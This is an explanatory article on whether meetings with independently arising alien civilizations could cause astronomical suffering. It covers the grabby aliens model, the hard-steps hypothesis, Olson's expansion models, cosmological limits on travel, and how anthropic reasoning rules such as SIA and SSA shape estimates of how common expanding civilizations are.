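# Conflict with Independently Arising Alien Civilizations as a Suffering Risk

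## What the worry is and what it depends on

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how such events might come about. One possible cause is a meeting between civilizations. If people or machines from Earth spread from galaxy to galaxy, then after millions or billions of years they may meet others who have spread from somewhere else. The two might trade or leave each other alone, but they might also fight, or threaten each other with whatever the other side most dreads. Nobody has observed another civilization, so the subject consists of arguments from physics, evolutionary biology and game theory, along with a good deal of guesswork.

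"Cosmically significant" sets a high bar. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to a figure cited in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni). *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) doesn't count even animal farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk has to exceed all present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

### Three classes of s-risk

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about, and aliens can figure in every class.

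In an incidental s-risk, suffering is an unintended side effect. For example, a civilization that expects to meet others might run detailed simulations of evolution on many kinds of planet to predict what those others will be like. If the simulated animals can feel, many generations of them would suffer from hunger and predation. This example comes from DiGiovanni and rests on the disputed premise that digital minds can suffer. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds simulated battles, which a civilization preparing for war might run in great numbers and in fine detail.

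In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, as an end or as a means. Sadism and revenge are examples. The case that matters most for alien contact is one in which a civilization threatens to create suffering minds because it knows the other side cares about such minds, even if neither wants suffering for its own sake. Baumann mentions such threats as a late stage of an escalating war.

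Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. One example would be wild animals on a great many planets living and dying as most wild animals on Earth do. Baumann finds this class the least worrying because there is no evidence that animal life is common in the universe. If a civilization had brought the animals to those planets, their suffering would count as incidental rather than natural.

### Strangers and descendants

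A civilization arises independently when its life, minds and culture developed without any influence from Earth. It shares physics and mathematics with humanity, and perhaps some effects of natural selection, but no history, language, values or technology.

Distant human descendants could become strange and hostile too. The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that colonists would diverge and fall into lasting conflict. A reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects this as Hobbesian and unpersuasive, but grants that any strategic discussion of the cosmic future should include s-risks. A civilization can also lose contact with its own colonies for purely physical reasons. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) calculated that if a civilization expands faster than about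 26% of the speed of light, signals from more than half of the volume it finally fills can never reach home. Near the speed of light, the share rises to seven eighths.

Still, the founders who launch the ships choose which values, institutions and commitments go aboard, and they can try to make these last. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) warns in *The Edges of Our Universe* that values may drift so far over billions of years that one might prefer to say new civilizations had replaced the old one. Such drift could undo a good start, but humanity has no influence at all over how alien civilizations start.

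Watching for expanding civilizations would not give Earth a head start on them either. Suppose a civilization D light years away begins expanding towards Earth at a fraction f of the speed of light. Light from the start of its expansion reaches Earth after D years and its ships arrive after D/f years, so the warning time is D(1/f − 1) years, ignoring the expansion of space. If the civilization starts a billion light years away, Earth gets a billion years of warning at half the speed of light and about ten million at 99%. In both cases, it has already been spreading for a billion years when astronomers first see it. Ord points out that an expanding civilization could also postpone any activity visible from afar, with only a modest loss, and stay hidden until the two civilizations meet.

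### The Fermi question and the edge of the reachable universe

Many stars are much older than the Sun, and a civilization with a head start of even a few million years could have spread widely by now. Yet astronomers see no trace of one. The question of why is called the Fermi question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, sort the answers into three groups: humans are alone in the observable universe, other civilizations exist but humans have not seen them yet, or others are already here. The worry about future meetings mainly concerns the second group. It has little to do with an invasion of Earth in the coming centuries, a risk that Turchin and Denkenberger call minuscule.

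An empty sky is weaker evidence that we will never meet aliens than it seems, because a fast-moving civilization arrives soon after its light does. *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (2021) builds on this effect. "Grabby" civilizations are ones that spread fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and keep new civilizations from arising there. Even if we were alone in the observable universe today, we could still meet aliens later, since two civilizations can travel towards each other from places that neither can now see.

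How far they can travel depends on the future light cone: all the places and times that something leaving Earth now could still reach or affect. In a static universe the cone would widen forever and take in every galaxy eventually. The real universe expands, and according to the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the gaps between such groups keep growing, and in the long run they double about every 12 billion years. Light crossing them makes less and less headway. Measured on today's map of the galaxies, the greatest distance it can cover from now on is

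$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt$$

where t₀ is the present, c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. Because a(t) ends up growing exponentially, the integral comes to a finite number. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years and Olson at 16.6.

Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It holds some 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that telescopes could in principle see, and it loses about three a year. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (a measure of how much the expansion of the universe has stretched light), so most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field picture are already out of reach. In roughly 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be cut off from every other.

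If ships travel at a constant speed, the distance they can reach is proportional to that speed, and the volume of the reachable region is proportional to the speed cubed. At 10% of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed.

According to Ord, two civilizations that set out today can affect some of the same places only if they are within 33 billion light years of each other, twice the radius of the affectable universe. A rival could therefore come from a volume eight times as large as the one humanity can reach. Civilizations that started earlier could come from farther away, up to about 79 billion light years.

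These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with other data, appear to depart from the standard model, which also treats it as constant. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats whether this reflects new physics or systematic error as the open problem. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports a 93.8% probability, under one simple model and given the chosen data and starting assumptions, that dark energy will eventually turn negative and the universe will collapse. The figures would have to be recalculated for such a universe. Ord considers another alternative, in which expansion continues without accelerating. The limit on travel then disappears, and in a large enough universe an expanding civilization eventually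 meets others on all sides, however rare they are, provided that their chance of arising is not zero.

### Five factors

How much present-day work could achieve depends on a product:

$$\text{harm averted} = M \times C \times F \times S \times R$$

M is the chance of a meeting, C is the chance that a meeting leads to conflict, and F is the chance that such a conflict takes a form that creates suffering. S is the scale of the suffering if that happens, and R is the share of it that present choices can prevent. The numbers in the table are invented and are not estimates. One unit of S is all the suffering on Earth in a year.

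| Invented case | M | C | F | S | R | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Conflict almost never creates suffering | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Every starting guess ten times too high | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Present choices change nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

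One small factor cuts the result a thousandfold, and correcting five tenfold overestimates would cut it a hundred-thousandfold. The result also has more room to fall than to rise. Raising all three starting probabilities to certainty would multiply it by only a hundred, but any of them could be far smaller than the guess.

Informed people disagree widely about M. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill thought one could reasonably give a 90% probability to aliens settling the star systems that humans would otherwise have settled. Ord replied that humanity is more likely alone in the affectable universe, though he called other civilizations "quite a plausible possibility".

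A meeting between civilizations need not end badly. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* contrasts conflict with "values handshakes", agreements in which each side gives weight to what the other wants, and treats the outcome as depending on each side's values. DiGiovanni notes that all parties have a reason to avoid destructive conflict, because it leaves everyone worse off than a compromise would. The well-studied causes of war between rational opponents could still apply to advanced machines.

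F is easy to overlook. A war between unfeeling machines over uninhabited star systems could destroy a great deal without hurting anyone. Suffering arises if the victims can feel, or if one side creates suffering as a weapon, which works well only against an opponent that cares about it. *Longtermist implications* therefore lists, without endorsing, the uncomfortable argument that a civilization descended from humans might bring about more suffering than others would, partly because its enemies may target its values.

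Physics allows for enormous numbers of minds. Tomasik observes that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilization that harvested more of it could run many orders of magnitude more minds than biology does. But the size of the affectable universe sets only an upper limit on the scale of a conflict, which might affect no more than a strip along a frontier.

R seems the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* objected that any meeting would be between superintelligent successors of both species, and that humanity's successor would by definition be better than people today at working out what aliens are like. If so, early research on the question is mostly wasted. The best answer is lock-in, the fixing of values, commitments or institutions for a very long time. If the first powerful AI systems or the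 first colonists carry fixed goals or bargaining habits outward, better knowledge may come too late to change them. Even then, people would have to predict whether a measure lowers or raises the risk, because a well-meant one could make R negative. DiGiovanni takes seriously the objection that nobody can foresee which present actions lower such risks.

The product also leaves out the suffering that simulations of possible enemies could cause, even in a universe where no enemy exists. An M of zero would therefore not remove every harm that expecting aliens might bring.

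### Why small chances might matter

If harms are weighted by multiplying their probability by their size, even very unlikely harms can matter. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm counts a thousand times as much as a certain harm one-billionth the size. Some philosophers distrust this calculation when the probabilities are tiny, especially if they are guesses.

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing intense suffering matters much more than creating happiness. On the strictest of these views, no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. A milder view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Anyone who holds one of these views has a reason to look at the worst futures first.

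DiGiovanni argues that others also have reasons to work on preventing s-risks. Moral theories disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all of them condemn vast involuntary suffering, so someone unsure which theory is right may find preventing it a relatively safe aim. Few people work on it, so easy opportunities may remain. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering alike, can accept all this and still put a flourishing future first if s-risks are improbable enough. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have goals other than making anyone suffer, both of which are general reasons to think s-risks improbable.

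## The grabby aliens model and when expanding civilizations would meet

M, the chance of a meeting, depends on how often expanding civilizations arise, when they start and how fast they travel. Astronomers have never seen one, so Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to Earth's history, the universe's current age and the apparently empty sky in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They estimate that expanding civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Both estimates depend on some disputed biology and on treating humanity as a typical case.

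### Hard steps

The model builds on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Evolution has to pass through a series of stages before it produces a technological civilization, and some of them may be hard steps, which are stages expected to take far longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are two candidates. Most planets stop being habitable before even one hard step happens.

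If a hard step takes a years on average, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time T is about T/a. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is about

$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

Nobody knows the waiting times a₁ to aₙ, but if they are the same on two planets, they cancel when we compare the planets' chances, and only Tⁿ matters. With n = 6, a planet with a window ten times longer is a million times as likely to complete all the steps. Suppose each of the six steps takes a trillion years on average. A planet habitable for 5 billion years then has about one chance in 50 million billion of completing them all, while a planet habitable for 50 billion years has about one in 50 billion.

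Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and almost no cell accumulates them all in a person's lifetime. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40% of people develop cancer.

The hard-steps model also predicts when the steps happen. On the few planets where all n steps occur, each takes about T/(n+1) on average, even if some steps are much harder than others, and about the same amount of time remains after the last step. This lets researchers estimate n from the history of a single planet.

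### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable two thousand times as long as another has 64 billion billion times the chance of producing one, provided the steps remain hard over the longer span. Nearly all civilizations should therefore arise in the very distant future, on planets around small, long-lived stars, but humanity appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

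Hanson and colleagues estimated how early humanity arose relative to other civilizations by combining the Tⁿ rule with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilizations would arise as early as humanity did, under nearly all the settings they tried. Even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, humanity would be among roughly the first tenth of civilizations if n = 6.

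That calculation assumes that early civilizations don't affect whether later ones can arise. Hanson and colleagues drop this assumption. If some civilizations spread across the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the space they hold, there is a deadline after which no new civilizations appear, even though trillions of years remain. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen before the deadline, and humanity's date is ordinary among such civilizations.

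### How the model works

In the model, grabby civilizations start at random places. The chance that one has started in a given region by time t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where the constant k sets how common they are. Each one expands in every direction at the same speed s and never dies out. Expansion stops where two fronts meet, and the meeting dates are the same whether the neighbours then fight or keep a peaceful border.

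To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scatter 100 million possible starts across a box of space and go through them from earliest to latest, deleting any whose location an earlier civilization had already reached. The remaining starts form one possible history of the universe. The simulation uses coordinates that expand with space, so galaxies stay in place while the civilizations' fronts advance.

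The model has only three adjustable numbers: n, k and s.

**The power n** is estimated from Earth's history. Hard steps can occur on Earth over a period of about 5.4 billion years, of which complex life has about 1.1 billion left. Setting 5.4/(n+1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and the same calculation with 0.4 gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They also argue that the power tends to be higher for a galaxy than for a single planet. The evidence from Earth is thin because it consists of two intervals from one planet, and the shorter interval is informative only if the origin of life was a hard step.

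**The birth rate**, set by k, is estimated from today's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of starting a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual among such starts. Today's date can then be treated as a random draw from all the starting dates, which fixes the birth rate to within about a factor of two. The estimate holds even if humanity never expands. But the typicality of our date is an assumption about observers rather than a measurement, and its consequences depend on whether one adopts the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption.

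We can estimate **the speed s** from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. We could see a civilization that started at a given moment in the past if its light has had time to reach us. But if it started close enough for its ships to have reached us too, humanity would never have evolved. The civilizations we could see must therefore have started in the shell between those two distances, and faster ships make that shell thinner. At half the speed of light, the shell contains 87.5% of the volume from which light could have reached us, and at 90% of light speed it contains 27%.

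If grabby civilizations hold half of all space, an observer in the free half sees none of them with probability

$$P(\text{empty sky}) = 0.5^{\,(c/s)^3 - 1}$$

| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 1 in 10⁸⁹ |
| 0.33 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 128 |
| 0.75 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

Observers who arise when less of space is taken are more likely to see an empty sky. Even after averaging over many starting dates, Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of light speed are very hard to reconcile with an empty sky. They conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

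### What the model predicts

Under these estimates, each grabby civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, that many galaxies would fill a ball with a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. The affectable universe is more than ten times as wide, so a civilization from Earth would meet neighbours on every side after filling less than a thousandth of the volume it could otherwise reach.

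The meeting dates do not depend on how fast civilizations expand. The model uses today's date to work out how full the universe is, so slower expansion has to be offset by more civilizations. At half the speed, there are eight times as many civilizations in the same volume. Neighbours are then half as far apart, so their fronts meet at the same time, and each civilization holds an eighth as many galaxies.

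A higher n brings meetings closer. It makes the birth rate climb more steeply, so that neighbours start at nearly the same time and have less room to grow. Hanson and colleagues give figures for two cases:

| | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of waiting times until a meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
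| Shortest 1% of waiting times | under 19 million years | under 6 million years |

The forecast is least reliable for the longest waits, which occur when humanity is among the first to arrive. In those cases, the (t/k)ⁿ rule is at its worst in matching a more detailed model of star formation. The simulations also leave out the acceleration of cosmic expansion, using a simpler expansion law under which a front can eventually reach any galaxy. This matters little if neighbours are a billion light years apart, but if expanding civilizations are much rarer than the model implies, acceleration could prevent them from ever reaching each other.

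### Olson's earlier models

Olson had been building models of this kind for years. According to the astronomer David Kipping, Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) was the first to take the expansion of the universe into account. Olson borrowed a formula that physicists use for bubbles spreading through the early universe. The share of space still free at time t is

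$$e^{-N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \int_0^t f(b)\,V(b,t)\,db$$

Here N(t) is the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached any given place by time t if none blocked another. The function f(b) is the rate at which they start at an earlier time b, and V(b,t) is the volume that one starting at b would fill by time t.

Hanson and colleagues kept this picture of spheres growing from random points, but changed f, the rate at which they appear. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, ties this rate to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, and in some versions removes planets recently hit by a gamma-ray burst. The rate doesn't include a hard-steps power law. It also excludes planets older than 6 billion years, so the long future of small stars doesn't count, which removes most of the puzzle of why humans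 are so early. Without any expanding civilizations, the average arrival date in the baseline version is 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, only slightly later than ours.

Olson also uses humanity's arrival date to set the overall rate, but works out separate scenarios in which humanity arrived at the average time or late. The 81 scenarios cover expansion speeds from 10% to 90% of light speed. The table gives baseline results. Its last column, the share of space already taken, is calculated from Olson's counts using the same geometry as the empty-sky formula.

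| Humanity's arrival | Expanders we should expect to see, at 0.1c | The same, at 0.9c | Share of space taken today |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average date | 35 | 0.013 | about 3% |
| One standard deviation late | 450 | 0.17 | about 36% |
| Two standard deviations late | 1,700 | 0.61 | about 82% |

Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) also models civilizations as growing spheres, but reasons from the self-indication assumption. Under both approaches, fast expansion is compatible with an empty sky. We should not expect to see even one expanding civilization in any of Olson's scenarios at 90% of light speed. But the two approaches' estimates of how much of the universe is occupied can differ by a factor of more than ten. If only 3% of space is occupied, the first meeting is probably much further off than Hanson and colleagues estimate.

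### Are red dwarf planets habitable?

Most of the long-lived stars that make humanity look early are red dwarfs, which are small, dim and very common. Their planets may be poor places for life because many would keep one side permanently facing the star, and flares could strip away their atmospheres. If advanced life never arises there, most of humanity's apparent earliness can be explained without aliens.

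Kipping prefers this explanation. Hanson quotes and answers Kipping's objections in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that red dwarf planets face more obstacles, but argues that most of these would hardly affect ocean worlds, which are common. In their paper, Hanson, Martin and colleagues add that red dwarfs would have to be almost entirely barren, not just less favourable, to remove the puzzle.

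One clear advantage of Kipping's explanation is that it also accounts for why we orbit a yellow star. A deadline gives red dwarf planets no more time than other planets, but they would still be more numerous. If they were good homes for civilizations, we should still expect to orbit a red star. Hanson concedes that our position is "modestly surprising", though he notes that planets of small stars have a smaller share of the energy available to life than their numbers suggest.

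Humanity's earliness is weaker evidence for grabby aliens than it first appears. If n = 6 and no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is still in about the first tenth of civilizations to arise, but a one-in-ten coincidence needs no special explanation.

### Were there any hard steps?

The other, more fundamental biological objection is that evolution on Earth may have involved no hard steps at all, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

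The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests that it was improbable. But Mills and colleagues suggest that similar innovations may have died out without leaving a trace, or that the first to succeed may have filled the available niche and prevented later ones from evolving. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired a photosynthesizing organelle directly from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired something very similar within the past 140 million years. Only three photosynthesizing species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

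Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow change of Earth's environment. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared soon after the planet became suitable for them. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

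Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position. Some steps were hard, but each may have needed hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet before the next could happen. If these delays add up to Δ, the last of n steps should come on average at

$$\langle t_n \rangle = \frac{nT + \Delta}{n+1}$$

If humans appeared four fifths of the way through a habitable span of 5.7 billion years, the best fit is four hard steps with no delays, or between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays.

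With a smaller n, expanding civilizations meet later and hold larger territories. But a smaller n does not remove the earliness puzzle if some red dwarf planets stay habitable for trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that humanity would then look very early even with two hard steps. The habitability of red dwarf planets therefore matters more to the argument than the exact number of steps.

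Watson suggests testing the hard-steps model by looking for planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life. If the model is right, these should be extremely rare, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a leading candidate for a hard step. Finding several planets with both oxygen and methane, a mixture that is difficult to maintain without life, would be strong evidence against the model. Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because some lifeless processes also produce it.

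### Meetings without hard steps

If there are no hard steps, intelligent life should be more common, which makes it harder to explain why we see no aliens. Kipping argues that civilizations like ours almost never become aggressive expanders. Hanson finds this hard to believe because, with about 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, the chance of a civilization expanding would have to be extremely small. Interstellar travel also looks feasible, and competition favours civilizations that spread.

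Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows how small that chance must be, using a model with no hard steps and three inputs: how often a galaxy produces an expander, how fast the expander spreads and how early the first one could start. If expanders travel at 10% of light speed and the first could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they fill half the universe by today even if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. If the first could start only at 7.3 billion years, expanders at 10% of light speed must arise in about one galaxy in 240,000 to fill half the universe by today.

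The filled share in this model is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which galaxies produce expanders and k is a constant (a different one from Hanson's). The universe ends up roughly half full only if λ falls in a narrow range. Ten times the rate that half-fills the universe leaves it 99.9% full, and a tenth of that rate leaves it about 93% empty. We don't know the real rate to within many powers of ten, and there is no reason in biology or physics to expect it to fall in that range. Hanson and colleagues place it there by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations start. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept the rest of their model and still think the universe is almost empty, with the nearest expander out of reach.

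### Is near-light speed believable?

Kipping also objects that near-light speeds are a convenient excuse for why we see nothing, and that no experiment could disprove the claim that civilizations expand that fast. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb argues that such speeds would take an unrealistic amount of energy and shielding. Hanson replies that he inferred the high speed from the data rather than assuming it. He notes that promising designs already exist for 15% of light speed, and that other civilizations may be millions or billions of years ahead of us. He adds that engineers will learn how fast ships can go long before anyone meets an alien.

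Hanson is right that the model infers the speed, but the inference only works if grabby civilizations exist. If engineers found that nothing can cross between galaxies at more than 15% of light speed, we could not lower s and keep the rest of the forecast. As the table above shows, if such slow expanders had filled half the universe, we would almost certainly see many of them in the sky. Since we have noticed none, we would have to conclude that grabby civilizations are much rarer than the model implies, or that we can't recognise them. Evidence about the limits of spaceflight could therefore count heavily against the model, which partly answers Kipping's complaint about testing.

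Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with n = 6, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. Loeb mistakenly concludes that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000. Hanson points out that this follows only if other civilizations have existed in the Milky Way. If none have, the ratio could be much lower and humanity's chance much higher.

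### Could expansion be quiet?

The empty sky is evidence only if expanding civilizations would be easy to see. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates that the territory of the nearest visible one would typically cover about 1% of the sky, or roughly two thousand full moons. Whether it would look unusual depends on its technology, which we can only guess at. A civilization that surrounds its stars with solar collectors would dim their visible light and give off heat instead, but one that draws energy from tiny artificial black holes might leave the starlight unchanged.

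Searches have covered little of the relevant space. One survey looked for waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found no galaxy-wide civilization, but Olson expects that finding one would require studying galaxies around a billion light years away. Hanson and colleagues assume that astronomers would already have noticed the large changes such a civilization makes, even without looking for them.

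Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that expansion would be hard to notice. Once a civilization has autonomous AI and robotic industry in space, it can send out small machines as backups, archives and observatories. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for such a civilization, and could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years. Ivliev expects the machines to use little power, copy themselves only within limits and leave living planets alone. The argument is conceptual, uses only rough calculations and concerns our own galaxy, but it shows that a civilization could spread widely without rebuilding galaxies.

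The effect of quiet expanders on the forecast depends on whether they stop new civilizations from arising. If they do, they still set a deadline by which other civilizations must appear. In this case, which Hanson and colleagues consider, the empty sky no longer rules out slow expansion, but the meeting dates stay the same because they don't depend on expansion speed. Slower expansion would make territories much smaller, with each holding 1/125 as many galaxies at 10% of light speed as at 50%. Astronomers might also find the edges of these territories as long, faint arcs across the sky.

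If the machines leave living planets alone, as Ivliev expects, civilizations have no deadline by which they must arise. Such expanders could not explain why humanity is early, and we could not infer from today's date how common they are. They might already have passed through the Solar System. Ivliev thinks it more likely that none ever came within reach, since even sparse probes should have left some artefacts here and nobody has found any. The lack of finds is weak evidence so far, because hardly anyone has searched the Moon, the asteroids or the stable orbits where a small, dead machine could last for a billion years.

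## How assumptions about observers change the estimate

Hanson and colleagues estimated how common expanding civilizations are by treating the date of humanity's appearance as typical. This is one way to reason from the fact that we exist, and philosophers have never agreed on which way is right. The choice affects the estimate more than most of the astronomy does. Given the same starting assumptions and the same lack of visible aliens, one rule implies that we almost certainly share the observable universe with other civilizations, while another implies that we are probably alone.

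### Two worlds and three rules

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses in which more observers like oneself exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class.

An invented example shows how far apart estimates can be under different assumptions about observers. Suppose a large region of space is either sparse or crowded, and the two are equally likely before we consider our own existence. If the region is sparse, one civilization arises and sees an empty sky, as we do. If it is crowded, 100 arise, of which 10 see an empty sky and 90 see aliens. All the civilizations have the same number of members.

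Under SIA, we count the civilizations in our position. The sparse world has one and the crowded world has ten, so the crowded world becomes ten times as likely as the sparse one, which gives it a probability of 91%.

Under SSA, we ask how likely a random member of the reference class is to see what we see. If the class includes every civilization, the chance is 100% in the sparse world and 10% in the crowded one, so the probability of the crowded world falls from 50% to 9%. If the class includes only civilizations with an empty sky, the chance is 100% in both worlds and the probability stays at 50%. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose the class.

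Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what we should do rather than what we should believe. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), the odds in the example stay even, but we take into account that everyone who reasons as we do will make the same choice. Suppose the choice makes life better in each civilization that makes it. In the crowded world, ten civilizations benefit instead of one, so a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, should give that world ten times the weight. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per head, should give it a tenth of the weight, because improving 10 civilizations out of 100 raises the average only a tenth as much as improving one out of one.

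| Rule | Weight on the crowded world |
|---|---|
| SIA | 91% |
| SSA, class of all civilizations | 9% |
| SSA, class of civilizations with an empty sky | 50% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 91% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 9% |

Armstrong derives this pattern from bets. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. At a price of x pounds, a total utilitarian expects

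$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

and should buy at any price below 67p, like someone who thinks tails has a probability of two thirds, as SIA implies. An average utilitarian counts the two gains on tails as one, expects ½ − x, and should stop at 50p, as SSA implies. If average utilitarians also care about one bystander, their limit rises to 57p, and with a great many bystanders it approaches 67p. Changing whom one cares about has the same effect here as changing the reference class.

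Each rule has a drawback. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" who relies on SIA. Two theories of physics fit all the data, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, so the philosopher favors that theory and tells physicists they don't need to run the experiment that would decide between them. SSA avoids this problem, but its estimates depend on a reference class of observers that people can define as they like. Before using ADT, we have to choose which moral theory to act on, and its weights measure how much each world should count in our planning, not how likely that world is.

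### SIA makes expanding civilizations common

SIA alone would push the estimated number of civilizations up without limit. The empty sky limits the estimate, because if expanders were too common, one would have reached us already. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) finds that combining the two gives an estimate near the highest density at which it would still be unsurprising that we haven't met anyone. The starting estimate for how easily life arises spans dozens of powers of ten, but the final estimate of how common expanders are is fairly narrow.

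If ships travel at 80% of the speed of light, alien civilizations will on average have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time ships from Earth arrive, and would eventually take most of the rest if humanity stayed at home. These figures are based only on who arrives first and don't account for whether anyone could take the space away afterwards.

Finnveden also concluded that total utilitarians who use decision theories like ADT should act much as if SIA were true. A commenter on the post pointed out an exception, which arises when comparing the hypothesis that only Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with the hypothesis that every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first hypothesis by two to one, because observers in exactly our position are twice as likely to exist under it. A total utilitarian using ADT also counts people on other planets who reason as we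 do, and so gives far more weight to the second.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, used SIA to estimate two things that matter for humanity's own future: the chance q that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, and the top speed v of expansion as a share of light speed. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours arise in empty space. The number that find themselves in our position is proportional to

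$$\gamma\, e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$$

where the exponential is the share of space still free and s is a constant that sums up the universe's history so far. Olson and Ord assume that every power of ten for γ is equally likely at the start. Averaging over all those possibilities leaves a factor of 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides the starting probability of each q by q, and that of each v by v³.

The effect on the estimated speed is large. Someone who starts out giving equal probability to top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed ends up 99.9% sure of the slower one, because slow expansion leaves room for far more civilizations like ours. A search that found no expanding civilizations would weaken this effect. If a survey could have spotted a share f of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us and found none, the divisor changes from v³ to v³ + f(1 − v³). In the same example, a survey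 with f = 1% lowers the probability of the slower speed to 98.5%, one with f = 50% lowers it to 63%, and a perfect one returns it to 50%. Olson and Ord do not say what f is for the astronomy done so far.

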